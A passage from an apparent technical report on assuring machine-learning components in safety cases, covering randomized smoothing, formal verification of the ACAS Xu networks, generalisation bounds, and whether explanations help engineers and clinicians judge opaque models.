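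However, the guarantee applies only to *g*, so an aircraft that ran *f* once on each image to save time would lose it. Voting takes a lot of computing. On a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify a photograph with 100 noisy copies, and for 12 per cent of photographs the vote was too close to give a result. Using 10,000 copies reduced that to 1 per cent but would have taken more than ten seconds per photograph.

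The guarantee also comes with a stated confidence, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph, and accepted a chance of up to one in 1,000 that any given certificate was false. That chance is far above a target of 10⁻⁹, but it can be reduced with little loss of radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, reducing it to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.5σ.

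Accuracy is a bigger problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifier used for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent correctly and had a certificate for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. Researchers have since improved the method by cleaning the noisy copies with an image-generating model before classifying them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that errors in the cleaning model's noise estimates distort the images. Training the classifier to handle those distortions gave the best certified accuracy so far on ImageNet.

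### Proof by constraint solving

Formal verification can check, without sampling, whether any input in a given region could produce a forbidden output. It does this by treating the network as a set of equations.

Each node in a typical network takes a weighted sum of the values before it and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If engineers knew which nodes would receive positive sums, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. Without knowing this, they have to allow for both cases at each node, and a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰.

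*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids trying most combinations of node states. The program adds the opposite of the desired property (for example, "the network advises the pilot to carry on") to the equations that describe the network, then searches for values that satisfy them all. It delays fixing each node's state for as long as possible. Once it had fixed about a tenth of the nodes, the limits on the remaining values often determined the rest. Any solution it finds is an input on which the network violates the property. If it shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property for every input in the region.

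### Proof by bound propagation

A faster approach calculates the range of values each node can take. Consider a toy network that receives a number *x* between −1 and 1 and has two hidden nodes:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden node can range from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges shows only that *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the requirement because it allows for h₁ and h₂ both being large, which can't happen. The program can then split the problem by the sign of *x*. When *x* is positive, h₂ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. When *x* is negative, h₁ is 0 and *y* is at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for every *x*.

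Without splitting, such a method is conservative, meaning it never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one. Splitting can resolve the uncertainty, although the number of pieces may become unmanageable. The best current verifiers combine the two steps, use tighter bounds than these simple ranges, and process many pieces at once on graphics processors.

### The collision-avoidance networks

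The best-known test of these methods is an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, but they worried about its size because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

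Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that give its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has 300 hidden nodes and about 13,000 parameters, and it scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Developers had tested an earlier version of the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks that accept a continuous range of inputs.

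Ten properties were specified and checked, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The checks produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and 5 ran out of time. For example, it was proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead within certain ranges of distance and speed. One of the proofs took 50 hours.

The counterexamples needed human judgement. Thirty-five broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This happened because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault lay in the rule. The other counterexample was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

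Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points. At one point, a network's advice stayed the same under any change of up to 0.025 in its rescaled inputs, but some change of up to 0.05 altered it. At another point, the same network's advice held under any change of up to 0.1. A certificate for one input therefore doesn't show how robust the network is at another.

Verification has become much faster since then. The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three programs settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

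### Proved but unexplained

No one had to understand the ACAS Xu networks to obtain these proofs. Katz and colleagues describe the structure of large networks as incomprehensible to humans, which is why they wanted a machine to check them. The verifier needs every parameter, so a supplier can't keep the parameters secret from whoever runs it, but nobody needs to know what any parameter does. After the proof, an engineer can be sure that a network never gives the all-clear in a specified dangerous situation and still not know why it advises a strong left turn rather than a weak one.

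In a safety case, such a proof can be stronger evidence than billions of hours of testing. It covers rare inputs as fully as common ones, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often each occurs. It also partly makes up for reviewers' inability to trace code to requirements, because it shows that the finished network meets a written requirement. Strong evidence is therefore possible for an opaque model if engineers can express the dangerous behaviour mathematically and the verifier can handle the network.

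### What verifiers can handle now

The 2026 competition illustrates the second condition well. The organisers ran 13 programs on 3,373 questions in the main track, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. The table shows its results on some of the questions.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Property proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
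| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved every property for it, including some that allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the design behind most recent large models, contain operations that are harder to bound, and the winner could not settle 77 questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

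The traffic-sign readers show the risk of relying on ordinary accuracy to judge robustness. Two of the three labelled more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly. Yet the winning program found a damaging disturbance for 36 of the 45 combinations of sign and disturbance size, and no program proved any of the 45 safe.

Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this usually reduces its accuracy. One set of networks learned to sort small pictures into ten categories despite changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The network with the best certified accuracy labelled 84 per cent of pictures correctly, and for 66 per cent there was proof that the label would stay correct under any such change. For similar networks trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were only about 57 and 35 per cent. Even the better result leaves a third of pictures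 without a guaranteed correct answer, whereas aviation allows a major failure only about once in 100,000 hours.

Developers can also choose a design that limits the network's sensitivity from the start. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and a program can use the winning label's lead over the runner-up to calculate a distance within which no change to the input will alter the label. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers of this kind with one to two billion parameters. Their certificates don't depend on random sampling, and certified accuracy continued to improve as the networks grew. This approach solves much of the problem of scale for new networks, but it can't certify an ordinary network that has already been trained.

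### Can assessors trust the verifier?

A verifier is itself complicated software and can make mistakes. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from a program that came fourth, 58 from another, and one from the winner. The runner-up had none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The contest organisers can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and they accept it unless another program finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, for example, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, though it had given wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate,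 simpler program can check.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds at every step, so an input very close to a decision boundary may pass in the proof and fail on the aircraft. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their program for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors were not a guarantee. A safety case that uses a proof has to show that the proof also applies to the installed version of the network.

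### Fog and fresh paint

Most proofs cover disturbances that are tiny compared with those that worry pilots. The radius in the smoothing example was 1.16. Brightening one of EASA's landing images, which contains 786,432 numbers, by one step in 255 moves it about 3.5, three times that radius. A thin cloud crossing the sun can change the image far more. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius, but fog changes many pixels by tens of steps and hides the features the detector needs. Fresh paint on a runway can completely alter a small part of the image.

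One set of competition problems tests robustness to camera movement instead of altered pixels. The winner proved that 93 of 100 indoor image classifications stayed the same, but only for tiny movements of one hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. It found counterexamples for six others. Some of these may not be real failures, because the problem lets each pixel vary separately within its range, which allows images that no camera could take.

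A more promising idea is to join the network to an image generator and verify them together. In another competition problem, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator creates those images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verifier considers four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Several programs proved 59 of 60 statements about how closely the steering follows a simpler mathematical model. These proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so engineers have to justify its realism as they would a simulator's.

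### Requirements that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs have a clear meaning. "An aircraft directly ahead and close" can be written as ranges of distance and angle. No such ranges exist for "an image that contains a runway", which is why developers turned to a learned detector.

Verification tools can prove narrower properties, but these may not rule out dangerous errors. The verification competition includes a simplified object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, about a hundredth the size of EASA's landing images. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still has the right label when the image changes slightly. The winning tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A runway detector could satisfy the same property while placing the runway several pixels from its true position, an error large enough to mislead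 the pilot.

Local robustness has a similar gap. Engineers can prove it around every image in a test set, but the next approach will produce an image outside all those small regions. They need some other reason to believe the network will handle that image, or a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs during operation.

### Generalisation bounds

Statisticians have tried to supply that reason with generalisation bounds, which EASA asks developers of learned components to provide. A bound limits the gap between a model's training error, r̂, and its error across the whole operational design domain, *r*. Vidot and colleagues give the basic form:

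Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The gap ε shrinks with more training examples and widens with the model's complexity, because a flexible model can fit accidental features of its training data.

For large networks, the simplest bounds are far too loose. If training could have produced any of *M* different models, and each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a textbook bound for *n* examples is

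ε = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, could take 2^32,000,000 forms, which makes ln M about 22 million. With a million training images, ε is about 3.3. Since an error rate can't be higher than 1, this bound gives no information. Even a network as small as those in ACAS Xu would need about 1.4 billion examples to bring ε down to 0.01, which is still a thousand times larger than a target of 10⁻⁵.

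More refined bounds depend on how far training moved the model from its starting point, rather than on how many forms it could have taken. Vidot and colleagues describe one family, PAC-Bayesian bounds, as well known for being tight. However, these bounds apply to a weighted vote among many models, so developers who deploy a single network must justify applying the result to it.

Developers can also freeze the network and measure its error on new images. This tests only one model, so *M* is 1, and a million images give an ε of about 0.0014 with 95 per cent confidence. This is again ordinary statistical testing, with the same limits.

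Like test results, all these bounds hold only if the examples resemble the inputs the model receives in service. An excellent bound for the detector trained at three airports would be no evidence of how well it works at a fourth.

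## What does an explanation add for the people who build and approve a model?

Knowing what a runway detector relies on could give engineers a firm reason to expect it to work at a new airport, which robustness proofs and statistical bounds don't provide. A detector that finds runways by their shape and markings should work there, but one that relies on the tint of a particular camera's images probably won't.

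A safety case can do without this knowledge. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents one for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and the brake's learned models do not explain their outputs. Development explainability is worth the effort where it supports a claim that other evidence supports badly. There are four main candidates:

- the model relies on relevant features of its input;
- the safety requirements are complete;
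- engineers know what caused a failure;
- a fix has worked.

### How the main methods work

Explanations can be local, describing a single output, or global, describing the whole model. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward expects accident investigators to need local explanations and developers to need mostly global ones, because developers have to predict when a model will misbehave.

**Feature attribution** is a local method that scores each input's contribution to one output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and treat the inputs as players who share the winnings.

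Take a toy model that estimates the chance that a patient can come off a ventilator. Its estimate is 10 per cent for a reference patient, 30 per cent if the patient is also awake, 20 per cent if the patient instead needs little extra oxygen, and 80 per cent if both are true. Wakefulness adds 20 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after oxygen. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

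φ(awake) = ½[(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.20)] = 0.40

φ(oxygen) = ½[(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.30

The two values add up to 0.70, the rise from 10 to 80 per cent. With more inputs, the average covers every order of the inputs, which requires the model's output for every combination of them. There are about 34 million combinations for 25 inputs, so programs usually approximate the average. The values depend on the choice of reference patient.

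**Saliency maps** apply the same idea to images and are also local. They shade each pixel by its influence on one output, often by calculating how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. These maps can mislead when the output has levelled off. If a detector's score for a runway is already close to its maximum, a small change to the decisive pixels may barely affect the score, so those pixels will look pale on the map.

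**Surrogate models** are simple models that imitate an opaque one. A program called LIME gives a local explanation by fitting a surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single input. Other programs give a global explanation by fitting one decision tree to the entire model. A surrogate can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a perfect match would make the original unnecessary.

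**Concept-based analysis** starts with a human concept, such as "wet runway". Engineers collect example images of it, find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates these examples from other images, and measure how often a step in that direction raises the output. The result describes a whole class of outputs, but it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

In **mechanistic analysis**, engineers look for the network's internal features, as the Stanford team did with dictionary learning on its runway network. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the output changes. This lets them trace a single output or study what a feature does across many images.

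### Following one claim down to its evidence

In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) offer a reusable template for this part of a safety case. According to Burr and Leslie (2021) in *Ethical Assurance*, its top claim is that a given model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its intended context. Engineers must first ask why the project needs interpretability at all, then fill in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, including the audience. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward gives the example of a requirement that investigators be able to explain individual decisions after an accident. Ward also asks developers to check that an explanation suits its audience and is faithful to the model.

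In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, while removing it late prolongs the patient's risk of pneumonia. Given one patient who was ready and one who was not, the network correctly identified the ready one 92 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum.

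The argument's top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement of timely prediction. One branch leads down through validation to the claim that the network has learned a valid clinical association, meaning that it relies on medically relevant features. Two smaller claims support this: the explanation method is a reasonable choice, and clinical evidence agrees with its results.

The evidence came from an attribution method called DeepLIFT, which compares each node's activity for a real patient with its activity for a reference patient, then divides the difference among the inputs. Jia and colleagues averaged the scores over all patients to turn local explanations into a global ranking. The top five inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and several of these inputs appear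 in a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, sex and age scored close to zero.

The claim about the method is the weakest part. It is supported by reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, such as its ability to handle levelled-off outputs, but not by any test of whether the scores were right for this network. The reference patient had the lowest value of every input, a combination that no real patient is likely to have. Average scores can also hide rare mistakes. If ethnicity shifted the output by 0.5 for one patient in a hundred and had no effect on the rest, its average score would be only 0.005.

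Jia and colleagues also used explanations to support a claim about robustness. They searched for small changes to one patient's record that would reverse the prediction, and every change they found altered at least five of the 25 inputs. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The search may also have missed a smaller change, as a search for damaging images can. They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but cannot establish safety by themselves, and that a network like theirs would often need clinical trials as well.

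### The rule about asthma

The best-known case for explanations comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate candidate. According to Verma and Gill (2021), it scored 0.86 on the measure that Jia and colleagues used, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

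Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, describes how a different model, made of readable rules, exposed a danger. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma tended to seek care sooner and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

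The team used logistic regression instead. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside the neural network, but the network had learned from the same data and had probably picked up the same pattern. The team could have tried to correct that one pattern, but they worried more about other harmful patterns that the network might have learned but the rule-based model had not.

In 2015 Caruana and others returned to the problem with generalised additive models, which are interpretable. In their simplest form, they calculate the probability of death *p* by adding up one curve for each risk factor:

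log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A doctor can look at each curve *f* and correct it if necessary. The asthma effect appeared again, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, reports that a history of heart disease or chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The curves can reveal the influence of treatment even when nobody suspects it. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reports sudden jumps in the death rate at particular values of a blood test, where the underlying risk should rise smoothly, probably because doctors treat patients differently above and below those values. Models built from such curves were about as accurate as neural networks on the same pneumonia records, so in this case making the model readable sacrificed little accuracy.

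Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught the asthma error. The test patients came from the same records, so those with asthma had received the same intensive care and survived as often as those in the training data. A model that had learned the error would have scored better than one that had not, and a larger test set would have shown the same result. According to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, the problem arose because the data showed how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care, while the hospitals wanted to know how likely they were to survive without it. Testing a model's answer to that question would have required the outcomes of similar patients who had stayed at home.

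A reviewer could also have found the error without an explanation. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two answers would be similar for low-risk patients, and the reviewer could have challenged it without seeing any model.

In a safety case, finding the asthma rule would count as discovering a missing requirement that predictions must not treat the benefit of hospital care as a reason to withhold it. Explanations can reveal such gaps, but they can't show that the requirements are complete. Some explanations would have missed even this gap. A ranking like the one in the ventilator study would have listed asthma as an important factor, and doctors would have agreed, but the ranking would not have shown that the model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong.

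### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In 2021 Delseny and colleagues found that engineers still lacked concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation of a learned model is correct. They left open how to decide when an explanation is acceptable for certification.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that can expose bad explanations. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. If a saliency map looks much the same afterwards, it can't be depicting what the original network learned. Maps based on plain gradients passed, and so did a method called Grad-CAM. However, Jia and colleagues note that a later evaluation by other researchers favoured Grad-CAM but not plain gradients. Passing the randomisation checks shows that a map depends on the network's training, but not that it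 highlights the right pixels.

Another simple test checks whether attribution scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods always pass because they are designed to produce that sum. Wrong scores can also pass. In the toy ventilator model, giving oxygen all 70 points and wakefulness none would produce the right total.

More demanding tests hide parts of the input and measure the effect. Suppose a runway detector is 90 per cent confident that an image contains a runway, and two explanations point to different parts of the image. These figures are invented:

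| Part named by the explanation | Confidence with only that part visible | Confidence with only that part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Runway markings | 80% | 90% |
| Surrounding grass | 20% | 80% |

Hiding the markings has no effect because the detector can use the runway's edges instead. A measure called sufficiency scores an explanation by how much confidence its chosen part preserves by itself, so the markings score higher. Another measure, comprehensiveness, scores an explanation by how much confidence drops when its chosen part is hidden, so the grass scores higher.

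Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three standard measures can conflict in this way. The third measure, infidelity, compares the output changes that the attribution scores predict with the changes that actually occur. They argue that people have to justify their choice of measure based on what the explanation is for. If the safety case claims that the detector can work from the markings alone, sufficiency is the relevant measure. If it claims that the grass makes no difference, engineers have to test that by varying the grass.

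The changes used in a test must also be of a kind that the model's training covered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires the scores of a faithful attribution to predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance. It also requires the model's training to have included inputs changed in that way. A grey square over part of a runway may disrupt a detector's output simply because no training image contained one. The ventilator study may have the same problem, because its reference patient was improbable.

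Recent results give engineers little reason to trust an attribution method on its reputation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on tables of data and found that none was best in every setting. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, on 116 internal features of a language model by comparing its scores with the effects of changing those features directly. In the simpler of two set-ups, the correlation was 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and −0.05 for the direction of its effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A method that performed like this on the pneumonia data might have flagged asthma as important, but it would not have helped anyone notice that its effect was backwards.

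Since 2021, researchers have replaced the vague question of whether an explanation is correct with several questions that engineers can answer by measurement. But no method has gained general approval, so engineers still have to test each explanation on the specific model, using changes that matter to the claim.

### Finding causes and checking repairs

After a crash, investigators want to know what caused it and how to prevent another. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these aims call for different explanations. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car around a track, and the car hits an obstacle. They rerun the simulation with various obstacles removed and treat the network as a black box throughout.

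The crash still happens when only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are left in the scene. But removing obstacle 3 from the original scene doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it. An investigator who stopped after reproducing the crash might have blamed obstacle 3 and recommended a fix that wouldn't have prevented it.

If the simulator is realistic, experiments like these can support a claim about what caused a failure, even though nobody understands the network. They identify what in the scene led to the crash, but they don't locate the fault inside the network. "Prevent" here means only that the car no longer fails in the same way, and it might now hit something else. A claim that a fix has worked therefore needs new tests of the whole system. Jia and colleagues add that developers should generate new explanations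 whenever they update a model, because the old ones describe the previous version.

Explanations can also help trace a mistake to the training data. Jia and colleagues trained two versions of their ventilator network, one with and one without patients who had needed their breathing tube again within 48 hours. The version trained with these patients wrongly predicted that one test patient was ready. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if a given training case counted slightly more. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases came from this group, and the team decided to leave the group out. One test patient is not enough to support a general claim, but the analysis gave the developers a specific change to try.

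### The objection about false reassurance

In 2021 the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods offer false hope to doctors who must decide about individual patients. A heatmap that highlights the right part of an X-ray shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. People tend to assume that it found what they would have looked for. The heatmap can be just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong. The three researchers recommended thoroughly validating a model's performance as a more direct way to establish trust. In *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues also warned that explanations which appear more rigorous or complete than they are encourage unjustified trust.

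This is a strong objection to treating one explanation as proof that one output is right. It is weaker when developers use many explanations to look for faults, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. Suppose reviewers check saliency maps for 500 runway images and find that 60 of the maps highlight a patch of sky. Engineers can replace the sky in those 60 images with other realistic skies and run the detector again. If its estimates of the runway's corners move, the detector has a real fault, even if the maps were unreliable.

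Even if all 500 maps had looked sensible, the detector could still have relied on the sky in a way that the method missed. Reviewers who approve a model because its explanations look right risk the false reassurance that Ghassemi and colleagues describe.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation can be direct evidence if it is exact and the claim is about how the model reaches its outputs. Interpretable models give exact explanations, because reviewers read the same curves that the model uses to compute its prediction. With an opaque model, the direct evidence usually comes from an experiment that an explanation prompted. For example, to support the claim that a detector ignores the sky, engineers can vary the sky across a representative set of images and report how far the predicted corners move. Assessors can judge that result without trusting a saliency map.

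An explanation of an opaque model can be supporting evidence if it has passed faithfulness tests that suit the claim, run on the version of the model that will enter service. It then gives assessors some reason to think that good test results will carry over to new conditions. It can't replace those results or supply a failure rate. The ventilator ranking falls a little short of this standard because nobody tested the scores against the network's behaviour, although the clinical agreement is good.

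Untested saliency maps and influence scores for single cases are debugging aids. Developers can use them freely, since a false lead mostly wastes time. The safety case should record any fault they reveal, the repair, and the tests that followed, not the maps and scores themselves.

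## When does the person using the system need an explanation?

Whether a pilot needs an explanation of the runway detector's output depends on what the safety case expects the pilot to do. A pilot on final approach has seconds to judge the output and no way to test an explanation, whereas developers can spend weeks checking one before they rely on it.

In the detector's least critical role, a misplaced outline is a minor failure only because the pilot will notice and ignore it. The safety case then relies on the pilot as a safety barrier, just as it might rely on a backup instrument. Anything the pilot needs to catch the error therefore becomes a safety requirement, which could include a clear view of the runway, time to act, training in how the display goes wrong, or an explanation of its output. If nobody can intervene in time, even a good explanation shown to the operator doesn't reduce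 the risk during the event.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes what an air traffic controller must do to oversee an AI tool. The controller watches for signs of trouble, such as false alerts and implausible predictions, judges how serious they are, and then accepts, modifies or overrides the tool's recommendation. Explanations mainly help the controller judge how serious the signs are. They are of little use to a controller who never suspects a problem or has no time left to act.

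### Three levels of autonomy

Delseny and colleagues argue that the explanation people need depends on how a system's failure would affect safety and on how autonomously the system operates. They distinguish three levels of autonomy.

A fully autonomous system has no operator to inform, so its approval depends on strong guarantees about its behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances. Explanations become useful after a catastrophic failure, when investigators have to find the cause and work out where else the same fault could appear.

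A system at the next level runs by itself but can hand control to a person, for example when it meets inputs unlike its training data. That person must quickly understand the situation, why the system has handed over, what problem remains and which actions are possible. Delseny and colleagues consider explaining the model's internal logic unnecessary here and possibly counterproductive, because the person may have to react fast. For example, the message "Runway position lost, go around" would help a pilot more than a map of the pixels that most influenced the model's output.

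Under supervised autonomy, a person monitors the system's decisions and overrides any that seem wrong. Delseny and colleagues think this person definitely needs explanations, but their two examples call for different kinds. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to know why the model chose it over the alternatives. A driver supervising a car needs to see at once the car's decision and the object that prompted it, perhaps through an overlay on the view of the road. How the model got from the object to the decision matters less to the driver.

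### Seconds to read and seconds to act

Suppose an aircraft is approaching to land at 120 knots when its detector makes a mistake and the cockpit display offers a written explanation. In an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists step-by-step explanations that averaged 189 words. An explanation of that length takes 47 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and the aircraft would cover about 1.6 nautical miles in that time.

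| Aircraft's position when the mistake appears | Time to touchdown | Time left after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles from touchdown | 150 seconds | 103 seconds |
| 2 nautical miles from touchdown | 60 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 200 feet above the runway | 19 seconds | None |

In the time left, the pilot has to compare the explanation with other information, decide whether to trust the detector, and start a climb if necessary. Judgement is slow even for people who aren't also flying an aircraft. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which online workers took about 17 seconds to classify a short product review and about a minute to answer a logic question. Looking at a heatmap is quicker than reading a paragraph, but the pilot still has to work out whether a bright patch over the grass means that the outline is wrong.

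EASA likewise sees no need for, or benefit from, a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. It suggests that users learn during training how the system works, so that they can interpret its behaviour from memory. EASA calls this "latent explainability". The system should inform the crew before it takes any action that will affect the flight, such as lowering the undercarriage. Fuller explanations can wait until afterwards.

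### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Doctors often have minutes rather than seconds, so time is less of an obstacle for them. The greater danger is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. An explanation strengthens the human barrier only if it makes people more likely to reject wrong advice. Better average accuracy doesn't show that it does, because someone who always follows a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will score 95 per cent without catching any of its mistakes.

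Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school entrance exam questions, helped by a model about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model reached 88 per cent, so the explanation did not improve accuracy.

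On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people given a wrong answer did about 5 per cent better if they also saw an explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on those reviews for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less.

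In a larger test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to identify the causes of acute respiratory failure in written patient cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary model improved this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an image-based explanation.

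The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Biased advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of explanations ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

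Newer medical results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

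The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is the most favourable to explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others received one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Diagnostic accuracy in the step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points higher than in the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than in the group given little or no explanation.

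Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice don't support their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. When it gave a plain diagnosis, they accepted 25.0 or 30.6 per cent, depending on whether the few accompanying words were correct. Part of the gain from reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoned version still did better after adjusting for whether the advice was correct, but its advantage was no longer significant when the comparison covered only cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong.

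The list of five possible diagnoses did worst. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists accepted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

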